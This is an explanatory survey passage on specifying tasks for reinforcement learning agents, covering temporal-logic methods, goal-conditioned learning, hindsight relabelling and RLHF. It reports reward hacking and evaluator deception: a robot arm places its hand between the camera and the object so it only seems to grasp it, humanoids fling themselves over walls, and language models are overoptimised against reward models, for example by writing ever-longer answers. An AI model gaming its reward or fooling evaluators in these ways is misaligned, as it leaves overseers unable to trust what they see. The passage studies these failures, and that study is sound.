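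DeepLTL trains on random lists, starting with short ones, and receives 1 for completing a list and −1 for touching something it should avoid. In Jackermeier and Abate's tests on a 7 × 7 grid of letters, it satisfied five complicated formulas 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 41% to 79% for LTL2Action. But like the plant penalty, the −1 can be outweighed by the benefit of finishing sooner. At a discount factor of 0.95, the 8-step route with a 5% chance of a plant at step 4 would score 0.59 and the clear route 0.54, so the agent would still do better by taking the risk.

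*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, a method that treats avoidance as a hard constraint. Alongside the usual value function, the agent learns to estimate the worst violation still to come. Training maximises return subject to staying safe where a safe path exists, and minimises the violation where none does. The policy receives only the current subgoal. If the agent hasn't reached that subgoal after a set time, it switches to another, provided the automaton allows one.

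GenZ-LTL also simplifies the policy's input. Once the subgoal is fixed, all that matters about a place is whether to reach it or avoid it, so the method replaces separate sensor readings for blue, green and yellow zones with one reading for the target and one for everything forbidden. Reaching blue while avoiding green then becomes the same problem as reaching yellow while avoiding blue, which leaves the policy far fewer situations to learn. This requires the sensors for all the facts to work alike, which is realistic for distances to coloured zones but less so for a task that involves both a spilled cup and a locked door.

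GenZ-LTL considers only one subgoal at a time, so it lacks the foresight that the other two methods were built to provide. If one coffee maker is near the robot and another is near the desk, it doesn't consider which one makes the whole trip shorter. In the example with locking doors, it could enter the wrong room. Guo and colleagues argue that solving each subgoal reliably matters more than foresight.

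All these methods train on randomly generated tasks, which works only if enough of them are solvable. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) used reward machines as tasks and paired them at random with grids of rooms, keys and doors. Most pairs were unsolvable. For example, the task might be to open a red door in a grid that had none. An agent trained on these random pairs solved almost none of the test problems. Agents did much better when the training program adjusted tasks and grids together, favouring pairs that were solvable but still difficult.

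### Testing the methods on unfamiliar formulas

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, April 2026) compares these methods on a common benchmark that includes a grid of letters, robots that move among coloured zones, and a robot arm. It tests them on familiar formulas, which come from the same distribution as the training formulas, and on unfamiliar ones. In the letter grid results below, a violation means that the agent did something the formula forbids.

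| Method | Success, familiar formulas | Success, unfamiliar formulas | Violations, unfamiliar formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% | 1% | 23% |
| DeepLTL | 83% | 70% | 3% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 94% | 0% |

LTL2Action takes the formula itself as input and almost always fails when the formula has a new structure. When DeepLTL fails on unfamiliar formulas, it is mostly because the run ended before the agent finished. RAD-embeddings, which trains a network to represent whole automata, scored 91% and 79%, better than DeepLTL. The order was similar elsewhere. On unfamiliar formulas in the coloured zones, LTL2Action succeeded 4% of the time, DeepLTL 71% and GenZ-LTL 96%.

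GenZ-LTL was also slightly faster on the unfamiliar letter formulas despite its lack of foresight, averaging 13.1 steps per success compared with 14.3 for DeepLTL. Nothing in the letter grid locks behind the agent, so short-sightedness adds only a few steps. The same four researchers developed both GenZ-LTL and the benchmark. That doesn't invalidate the results, but an independent comparison would be more convincing, especially one with tasks where short-sightedness can cause failure.

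The benchmark also includes tasks that never end. In response tasks, the agent must visit one place after each visit to another. Recurrence tasks require visiting several places again and again, and persistence tasks require reaching a place and staying there. All of these tasks also include places to avoid. The table shows how often agents entered a forbidden place. It omits LTL2Action, which can't handle endless tasks. GCRL-LTL, an older method, searches the automaton for a path and combines separately trained skills to follow it.

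| Endless task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, response | 47% | 21% | 1% |
| Letters, recurrence | 56% | 37% | 3% |
| Zones, response | 44% | 32% | 5% |
| Zones, recurrence | 46% | 34% | 4% |
| Zones, persistence | 23% | 17% | 4% |

The hard constraint clearly helps, but every test run stops after a set number of steps, while the formulas apply forever. If an agent has even a tiny constant chance of a violation at each step, like the robot that slips once in 10,000 steps, its probability of satisfying the formula is 0. The violation rate per run is more useful in practice, although LTL does not measure it.

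The tasks are also far from real work. Places are letters or coloured zones, and the robot arm reaches for regions of space without grasping anything. At every step, the agent receives exact information about which facts are true, whereas a real robot has to infer them from its sensors. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) examines when a robot's sensors provide enough information to express a task at all. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the environments are abstract and the set of formulas is limited. They also list handling facts that never appeared in training as an open problem, so an agent that can follow new formulas about coffee and desks can't necessarily follow one about printers.

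### Scoring partial success

Under an LTL formula, a robot that almost reached the desk scores no better than one that never moved. Signal temporal logic, a related logic for continuous quantities such as distance and temperature, adds a graded score called robustness. The score is positive if the formula holds and negative if it doesn't, and its size shows by how much. For "the robot is less than 1 metre from the desk", the score is 1 minus the distance in metres, so a robot 4 metres away scores −3. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score over a period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

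*Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks* (Zhao and Campos, 2021) explains why this score is awkward as a reward. It applies to a whole trajectory, so the agent gets no feedback until the end, and the designer has to set time limits for each part of the task. Joining requirements with "and" also hides progress, because improving anything but the worst part leaves the score unchanged. Finally, the score depends on the choice of units. If a robot is 0.2 metres clear of the plants and its coffee is 5 degrees above the minimum temperature, the plants set the score at 0.2. If the clearance is measured in centimetres, it becomes 20, and the coffee sets the score at 5. By choosing units, the designer has unintentionally set a weight between plants and coffee.

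Zhao and Campos use a related logic and an automaton to give the agent a graded reward at each step. They consider LTL too hard for most users to learn, so their users write goals with five plain commands ("reach", "drive", "avoid", "minimize" and "maximize"). Software then translates these into logic. "Drive" means getting a quantity into a range and keeping it there, so users don't need to distinguish F G from G F.

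*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses the automaton only to rank trajectories, and trains a network to predict a reward that agrees with the rankings. In one version, trajectories that complete more subgoals in the right order rank higher, and ties are broken by which trajectory ends closer to the next subgoal. Because only the ranking matters, designers don't have to decide how much a subgoal is worth, but they still have to choose a measure of distance. Straight-line distance, for example, would favour a robot stuck on the other side of a wall from the desk over one halfway along the corridor that leads there.

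## Goals as an input to the agent

A designer can also skip the reward formula and give the agent a state to bring about, such as the square a robot should reach or the spot where a box should end up. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), gives the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. One trained policy can pursue many goals, and a user sets a new task by changing g instead of writing a new reward. The goal is often a set of coordinates, but it can also be a sentence or a picture.

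The usual reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. Some researchers use 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, which ranks policies in the same order. The value function also takes the goal as an input, so Q(s, a, g) estimates the return from taking action a in state s while pursuing g. Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced neural networks of this kind in 2015 as "universal value function approximators". Neighbouring goals tend to need similar actions, so a network that has learned to reach one goal can learn to reach nearby ones more quickly.

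This reward has no weights to balance, but early in training it is almost always 0. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has n steps to match a random target row. With 13 bits, there are 8,192 possible rows. An agent that hasn't yet learned to use the goal sees at most 14 of them in a run, so it hits the target less than once in 500 runs. With 40 bits, the chance is below 1 in 25 billion. A bonus for visiting new states doesn't help, because there are too many to visit.

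### Learning from failed runs

Suppose the office robot sets out for the desk but ends up in the mail room after three moves. It has learned almost nothing about reaching the desk, but the same moves are a successful example of reaching the mail room. Hindsight experience replay stores the run twice, once with the desk as the goal and once with the mail room as the goal.

| Move | Reward if the goal is the desk | Reward if the goal is the mail room |
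|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent learns from the relabelled copy that the third move is worth 1 when the goal is the mail room. With a discount factor of 0.95, the second move is worth 0.95 and the first 0.90. After many failures that end in different places, the network has examples of reaching most of the office, and it can generalise from them to reaching the desk.

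Swapping the goal works because the goal affects which moves the robot chooses but not where those moves lead. It requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) traces this relabelling back to Leslie Kaelbling's work in 1993 and lists two more assumptions: the reward is all-or-nothing, and the designer supplies a function that turns any state into the goal it achieves.

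Deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network, solved the bit-flipping problem with up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 with relabelling. The threshold seems to depend on the implementation. In *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), plain deep Q-learning learned nothing even with 8 bits, while the version with relabelling learned with 8 and 16.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, to hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and to pick up a box and hold it in the air. Each goal was a target position for the object, with a tolerance of 7 cm for the box and 20 cm for the puck. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none of them without it. The best method stored four extra copies of each step, with goals drawn from states the arm reached later in the same run. Relabelling helped even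 when the arm only had to reach one target, but the arm learned faster when trained on many.

Rewards based on the distance between the object and the target failed on every task, with or without relabelling. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that such a reward penalizes an unskilled arm for knocking the box the wrong way. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

The agent needed help to learn the picking-up task, so the team started half of the training runs with the box already in the gripper. The team later found that it could instead place some of the targets on the table. When *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out this starting position, relabelling alone failed every time on one of the three tasks, apparently the picking-up task. The original team's policy succeeded in two of five attempts on a physical robot, and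 in all five after the team retrained it with about a centimetre of random error in its observations.

### A classifier in place of a reward

Hindsight replay still computes a reward for every stored step. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can learn without computing these rewards. Their method trains a classifier to tell whether a state came later in the same run as a given state and action or came from a random run. The training data contains equal numbers of both cases.

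Suppose the robot is in the corridor and the coffee room accounts for 5% of all the states in its records. After a left turn, 30% of later states are in the coffee room, and after a right turn, 10% are. Shown "left turn, coffee room", the best possible classifier gives odds of 30 to 5, or 6 to 1, that the pair is genuine. For a right turn the odds are 2 to 1. A robot that wants coffee should therefore turn left. In general, the best classifier's output f satisfies

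exp f(s, a, g) = p(g | s, a) / p(g),

where p(g | s, a) is the share of later states that match g after action a in state s, and p(g) is the share of all states that do. The divisor is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice.

The method picks the later states at random, and the probability of picking a state falls by a factor of γ with each additional step ahead, just as the weight on a discounted reward does. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that p(g | s, a) is then the value function for a reward equal to 1 − γ times the probability of being at the goal on the next step. The method works without the designer writing this reward or the agent computing it.

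However, the records mix runs with different goals. The classifier learns how often a left turn has led to the coffee room across all goals, which may differ from how often it would if the coffee room were the goal. To prove that the policy still improves, Eysenbach and colleagues had to discard runs that the robot would have been much more or less likely to produce under the relabelled goal. Discarding runs could make the results worse in practice, so they didn't do it in their main experiments.

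Contrastive reinforcement learning was the only method compared that learned to move an object from one bin to another, the hardest of the tasks in which the agent received exact positions. Given camera images instead, it succeeded on that task less than half the time, but the other methods made no progress.

### Networks of up to 1,024 layers

Most reinforcement learning uses networks of two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with far deeper networks. To keep training stable, they added shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block and normalised the signal at every layer. The agents trained in 512 simulated environments at once, for 100 million to 400 million steps, with no demonstrations. An agent's score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that it spends close to its goal.

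| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged "ant", big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Performance improved on all ten tasks. The largest relative improvements were on tasks where the shallow network scored almost nothing. For example, the humanoid in the big maze improved about a thousandfold but still spent only 6% of its time at the goal.

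Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. The humanoid trained with 4 layers fell over or threw itself at the target, while the one trained with 16 layers walked. In the U-shaped maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers. Training took 134 hours at that depth, compared with 3 hours for 4 layers.

Wang and colleagues investigated why deeper networks did better. In a maze where the ant must first walk away from its goal, the 4-layer network rated positions by their straight-line distance to the goal, while the 64-layer network's ratings followed the corridors. In another experiment, one network collected experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when a deep network had collected the experience, but both did badly when a shallow network had collected it. Depth therefore seems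 to help an agent both find useful experience and learn from it.

The gains did not extend to every method or setting. Common algorithms that learn from a reward barely improved beyond 4 layers. In the two humanoid mazes, one of these algorithms, soft actor-critic, learned faster at first than the 64-layer contrastive agents, which never clearly overtook it. When the contrastive agents learned only from a fixed dataset, going from 4 to 64 layers made them drastically worse in two of three environments.

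*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the benefit of depth can be achieved with less compute. It trains the network to predict when the agent will reach the goal, using the statistics that medical researchers apply to survival times. If a run ends before the agent reaches the goal, it counts as evidence that the goal takes at least that long to reach. The resulting agents scored two to eight times as high as Wang and colleagues' on long walking tasks and about the same on arm tasks.

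*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) builds on that method by training the network's internal distances to match travel times. In all four ant mazes, its 4-layer value network learned faster than the earlier methods did at any depth up to 64 layers. Its 8-layer agents reached the goal in more than 97% of test runs, compared with 34% to 92% for the other methods. Every method trained for 100 million steps, fewer than Wang and colleagues had used for the hardest mazes, and this may have limited the deepest networks. The new method failed on the arm tasks, where the contrastive agents succeeded.

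### Learning goals from a fixed dataset

The standard test for learning without practice is *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024). Its 85 datasets come from eight types of environment, including mazes, a robot arm that moves cubes, and a drawing program, and contain states and actions but no rewards. The agent must learn to get from any state to any other in as few steps as possible, and is tested on five pairs of start and goal for each task. Some goals require stitching, or joining parts of different runs into a route that no single run followed. The longest maze takes about 3,000 steps, and the largest puzzle has 24 parts.

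Small errors add up over such distances, because a standard algorithm estimates the value of each state from its estimate for a state slightly nearer the goal, which in turn depends on another estimate. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, shorten this chain with DCRL, which repeatedly cuts each recorded stretch in half and learns the short pieces first. If value shrinks by a factor of 0.95 per step, two four-step halves each have a value of 0.95⁴, or 0.81, and the whole stretch has the product, 0.66. A stretch of 1,024 steps then needs 10 rounds of combining instead of about 1,000. A separate part of the training joins pieces of different runs to find shorter routes.

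The table gives success rates, in per cent, on the five hardest long tasks. SHARSA, a hierarchical method, had the best average before DCRL.

| Task | Contrastive RL | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 62 | 42 | 93 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 5 | 1 | 90 | 100 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 6 | 0 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 22 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 17 | 55 | 64 |

The giant maze and the puzzles in OGBench are close to solved, but the tasks with eight cubes are not. Task length alone can't explain the difference, because the cube tasks are shorter than the maze. Many researchers now also use a version of OGBench with one fixed goal and a written reward, as in *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026), so a high OGBench score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent can pursue goals it is given.

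### Accepting any reward after training

A goal is a rather limited description of a task, and another family of methods lets the user supply a full reward function after training. These methods learn which states a policy visits separately from the rewards assigned to those states.

In the office example, the short route crosses a plant at step 4 and reaches the desk at step 8. With a discount factor of 0.95, its discounted totals are 0.66 for deliveries and 0.81 for trampled plants. The clear route's totals are 0.54 and 0. These totals are called successor features. Once an agent has them for both routes, it can compute each route's return for any pair of weights by multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results. If a delivery earns a reward of 10 and the designer raises the plant penalty from 1 to 2, the agent will switch from the short route to the clear one without retraining.

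Someone still has to choose the features, and a designer who forgot the plants would leave them out here too. The successor measure avoids that choice by keeping a total for every state. Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after taking action a in state s. The value of the action under any reward r that depends on the state is then

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′),

summed over all states s′. For a large environment this table is far too big, and it changes with the policy. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) compresses it into two neural networks, a forward one, F, which describes where an action leads, and a backward one, B, which describes how to reach a state. Each outputs a short list of numbers, and their product approximates M. A third list, z, identifies the task:

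M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′), with z = Σ r(s′) B(s′).

Substituting the first expression into the formula for Q gives Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z, so the agent takes the action that maximizes this product. To set a task, the user scores a sample of states, and the software computes z from the scores. Reaching a goal state g is the special case in which g scores 1 and all other states score 0, so z = B(g). If the two networks reproduce M exactly for every z, the resulting policy is optimal for every reward.

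They can't in practice, because a short list of numbers can't distinguish every state. As *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features B has learned. If those features barely separate the plant's square from the one next to it, any penalty that keeps the agent off the plant also keeps it out of the corridor. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) proves a further limit for objectives that aren't sums of rewards. In its example, the best policy acts uniformly at random, and the forward-backward method can miss it.

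Training is also awkward because F has to predict the behaviour of policies that depend on F. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) instead predicts where the behaviour in the dataset leads and derives a policy from those predictions. *ABI* (2026) trains no policy of its own and uses its predictions to choose among actions that existing policies propose.

### A destination without a route

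A goal state specifies where the agent should end up, but not how to get there. If the office robot's goal is "at the desk with coffee", a perfectly trained robot tramples the plant, just as it would if the reward function had a plant penalty of 0. The designer can't raise the penalty to prevent this, because a goal state doesn't include one.

Making the goal a complete state, as OGBench does, can prevent some harm. If the state records the condition of the plants, the robot can't reach a goal with healthy plants after crushing one. But a complete state also specifies the position of every chair, which the designer doesn't care about, and it still permits any harm that doesn't show in the final state, such as bumping into a colleague on the way.

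Trained agents exploit this freedom. When Bohlinger and Peters gave a simulated robot dog the goal of moving at a given velocity, the contrastive agents learned to fall over in the right direction, which ended their runs within about 40 steps. In Wang and colleagues' U-shaped maze, the humanoid agent with a 256-layer network threw itself over the wall instead of walking round it, which would wreck a real robot.

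Some of the trouble comes from rewarding the agent only for reaching its goal. An agent that only minimises the time to its goal has no reason to slow down, and Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues saw a humanoid lunge at the target and fall when it got there. They changed the objective so that the goal counts as reached only if the agent stays there for several steps in a row. Bohlinger and Peters have their network predict the time spent near the goal as well. Without that prediction, their humanoid spent about 40% less time at the goal.

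For everything else that matters along the way, Bohlinger and Peters add a cost measured in time. A run that takes τ steps counts as taking

τ + λ × (sum of the costs along the way),

where λ is a weight. If trampling a plant has a cost of 1, the short route counts as 8 + λ steps, so the robot prefers the clear route of 12 steps once λ is above 4. Unlike the original plant penalty, this threshold doesn't depend on the discount factor. It does still depend on the lengths of both routes, and if the clear route grows to 16 steps, λ has to be above 8.

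Bohlinger and Peters reintroduced hand-tuned weights when they added a penalty to stop the robot dog from walking backwards to its goal. The same penalty kept the dog from climbing boxes more than a few centimetres high, so they removed it for that task, and the dog climbed the boxes backwards. Their agent's velocity was off by 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second, compared with 0.07 for an agent trained with a conventional hand-written reward. The conventional agent had twice as many training steps, but a well-tuned reward still seems to be the better choice for a robot with one task.

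Another remedy is to give the agent a sequence of subgoals, each with places to avoid, as the methods that follow temporal logic formulas do.

### Choosing the goals and the test of success

Someone also has to decide which facts count as the goal and how close the agent must get to it. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that this is rarely difficult, since a goal such as a box's position can be read off the state. But if the goal is the box's position and the arm never touches the box, relabelling sets the goal to where the box already was, so the arm counts as having succeeded from the first step and learns nothing about moving boxes. Bohlinger and Peters attribute their failure on the arm tasks to this lack of movement, and suggest including the gripper's position in the goal so that it reflects progress towards the box.

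Relabelling also determines what counts as good behaviour. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) shows that relabelling a run with its final state amounts to assuming a reward that gives an infinite penalty for ending anywhere else and does not depend on anything that happened earlier. The paper points out that this is rarely what people care about, and proposes relabelling each run with the task it serves best, where a task can be any reward function, not just reaching a state. The plants can then count again, provided that one of the candidate rewards takes them into account.

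### Luck and hidden causes

Relabelling can make a risky action look more reliable than it is. Suppose a shortcut gets the robot to the desk in one step half the time and otherwise drops it in a basement it can't leave, while the corridor always takes five steps. At a discount factor of 0.95, the shortcut has a value of 0.48 and the corridor 0.77. If the robot tries the shortcut ten times, succeeds five times, and stores four relabelled copies alongside each attempt, the successes produce 25 records of reaching the desk. The failures produce only five records of missing it, because their relabelled copies have the basement as the goal. The shortcut then appears to work 25 times out of 30, which raises its estimated value to 0.79, so the robot chooses it over the corridor.

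The contrastive classifier avoids this mistake because it samples what followed the shortcut whether or not the robot reached the desk. Survival methods avoid it by counting failed attempts. But many methods that do well on long routes assume that the results of actions don't depend on chance. Park and colleagues warn that such methods are too optimistic when this is false, and Jeon and Lee list the same assumption as a limitation of DCRL.

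Data that someone else collected can mislead an agent even when there is plenty of it. In the workshop paper *Causality in Goal Conditioned RL*, Malenica and Murphy (2023) studied methods that learn which actions were taken in runs that reached a goal. They found that these methods can learn poor policies when something unrecorded influenced both the action and the outcome, which they consider a particular risk in healthcare.

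Suppose a phone app prompts people to walk, and people felt well on half the days in its records. On those good days, the app sent a prompt 80% of the time and people met their walking target 80% of the time. On bad days, both figures were 20%. The prompts had no effect, and nobody recorded how people felt. Even so, people met the target on 68% of the days with a prompt and 32% of the days without one. An agent with the goal "meet the target" would learn from these records to send prompts constantly, including to people who are ill.

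An agent that gathers its own experience doesn't have this problem, since its choices can't depend on something it never observes. But in medicine, that would mean trial and error on patients, which should be avoided. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the contrastive method to such records. It replaces the recorded futures with simulated ones, chosen so that the estimated chance of reaching the goal is never higher than the true chance. An agent trained on these estimates won't overestimate what the prompts achieve, but it may also pass over a treatment that works.

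## Learning a reward from human comparisons

A backflip is hard to state as a goal because the robot ends in much the same position as it started. It is also hard to write as a reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip. The function produced a backflip, but it was less elegant than one a simulated robot learned from less than an hour of a person's judgements.

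The method behind the better flip comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People watched pairs of short video clips of the agent and said which was better. Software learned a reward function from their answers, and the agent trained on it. People only have to recognise good behaviour, which is easier than writing a reward for it or demonstrating it.

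### Fitting a reward to people's choices

The agent starts by acting at random. Software cuts its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds and shows a person two at a time. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says that they can't compare the two, in which case the software discards the pair. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict, for each step, a reward that would explain these choices. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent's policy to maximise the predicted reward. All this happens at the same time, so the person soon sees clips of the improved policy and can correct the reward model's mistakes about the new behaviour.

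To connect rewards to choices, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

For sums of 3 and 1, this is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. Equal sums give 0.5. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

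The reward model learns by minimising a loss, which for each comparison is −log P of the clip the person chose. If the person picks the clip with the sum of 3, the loss is 0.13. If they pick the other one, the loss is 2.13. In that case, training raises the predicted rewards in the chosen clip and lowers them in the rejected one. For a tie, the loss is the average of these two losses.

The actual system assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This assumption lowers the 0.88 probability to 0.84. The team trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and averaged their predictions. It asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, although choosing pairs at random worked better on some tasks.

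### Robots and Atari games

The main tests used tasks that already had a reward or game score, which the researchers hid from the agent but could use to measure success. They also ran versions in which a program answered the comparisons perfectly according to the true reward.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons made by a program that used the true reward, agents did slightly better than those trained on that reward directly, perhaps because the learned reward gave more useful signals along the way. On one task, a four-legged robot did better with human comparisons than with the program's, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

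Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. With the program's answers, agents matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong, but never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human answers usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. But on Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the score with the same algorithm. An agent driving at random rarely passes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, but people rewarded any progress towards passing one.

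Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write more bluntly in *Learning through human feedback* that the method didn't work at all on Qbert and Breakout. The paper's Breakout scores of 20 to 50 came from agents trained on the program's answers.

The comparisons took people between 30 minutes and five hours per task. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated $36 for labour at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing, so labour no longer cost far more than computing. But each result with human feedback comes from a single run.

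The robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons and some 70 hours of simulated practice. The team also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. No reward existed for these behaviours, so they demonstrate the method's purpose better than the standard tasks do. But the researchers gave the feedback for all three themselves, so only the standard tasks show that outsiders can teach an agent this way.

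### A hand in front of the camera

In another experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so it appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators, who saw a flat image, preferred these clips. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

The reward model correctly predicted what the evaluators would choose, so more comparisons of the same kind would only have confirmed that the trick worked. Fixing the problem required someone to notice what the evaluators had missed, which is harder in a long computer program than in a grasp.

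In Pong, when the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and hit the ball back and forth endlessly. The early clips showed only clumsy play, so the reward model had to extrapolate to long rallies and overestimated their value. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this error.

A learned reward can also depend on the agent trained alongside it. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that some learned rewards fail to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model may have corrected only the mistakes its original agent made, and a new agent can make different ones.

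### From video clips to chatbots

This method, applied to written answers instead of clips, became the standard way to turn a language model into an assistant and is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers used it from 2019 to train models to summarise texts, and OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes the classical version as three phases: the language model imitates good answers, a reward model learns from comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the language model against the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Many newer reward models are language models that write a verdict, often with reasons, instead of producing a single number. *Scaling Laws for Generative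 Reward Models* (2026) uses such verdicts as the comparisons for DPO while the language model trains. Developers now also use tests and rubrics where they can specify in advance what a good answer must contain.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and optimising it hard enough eventually makes the results worse, a problem called overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this in language models. Because human comparisons would have cost too much, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters provided the labels instead. The researchers trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against these smaller models and checked how the gold model scored the results.

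They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. They measured how far each had moved from the original language model by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it is about log *n* − 1, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

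best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β how strongly it harms them later. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-*n* gain peaks at 1.25, when *d* is 2.5 and the software picks from about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers the gain falls to 1.16, even though the chosen answer's score from the small reward model keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

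Random error explains part of this. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus noise, the highest-scoring answer usually has both high quality and positive noise. When quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 4 points above average has an expected true quality only 2 points above average. But such noise can't make the true reward fall, since a higher score still means a better answer on average.

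The fall happens only if the reward model's errors get worse as answers become less like those in the comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. The language model then writes longer and longer answers, well after the extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments.

The experiment probably understates the problem. Its gold model was right by definition, so the experiment leaves out errors like the one with the robot's hand, in which a human evaluator is fooled.

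### Why low error doesn't guarantee a good policy

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that it hasn't seen. A good result is weak evidence that the model will remain accurate under optimisation, because optimisation favours answers that the model overrates. Suppose a reward model scores 99.9% of randomly chosen answers correctly and gives the other 0.1% absurdly high scores. A random set of 1,000 answers will still contain at least one overrated answer 63% of the time, and choosing the highest-scoring answer in the set (best-of-1,000) will then select an overrated one.

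*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proved that a reward model can agree with every comparison and still produce the wrong policy. In one of its examples, an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. Someone who compares clips of the outcomes prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing. A reward model that assigns the win a reward of 9 instead of 11 fits all these preferences, but it makes the gamble worth −0.5 on average, so the agent plays safe.

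People's inconsistency can help here, because how often they choose the worse clip indicates how much better the other one is. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone would choose the safe clip over the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. The reward model could in principle learn the difference from those rare choices, but nobody collects enough answers about one pair to do this.

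Another of their examples uses a robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 points to every step changes no prediction about clips of equal length, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. But the robot now gains 1 point per step, so it does best by never reaching the goal. Christiano and colleagues had removed endings that depended on the agent's behaviour because an early ending can give away the task. This also made every run the same length, so adding a constant does no harm. Rewards inferred from demonstrations are ambiguous in a similar way.

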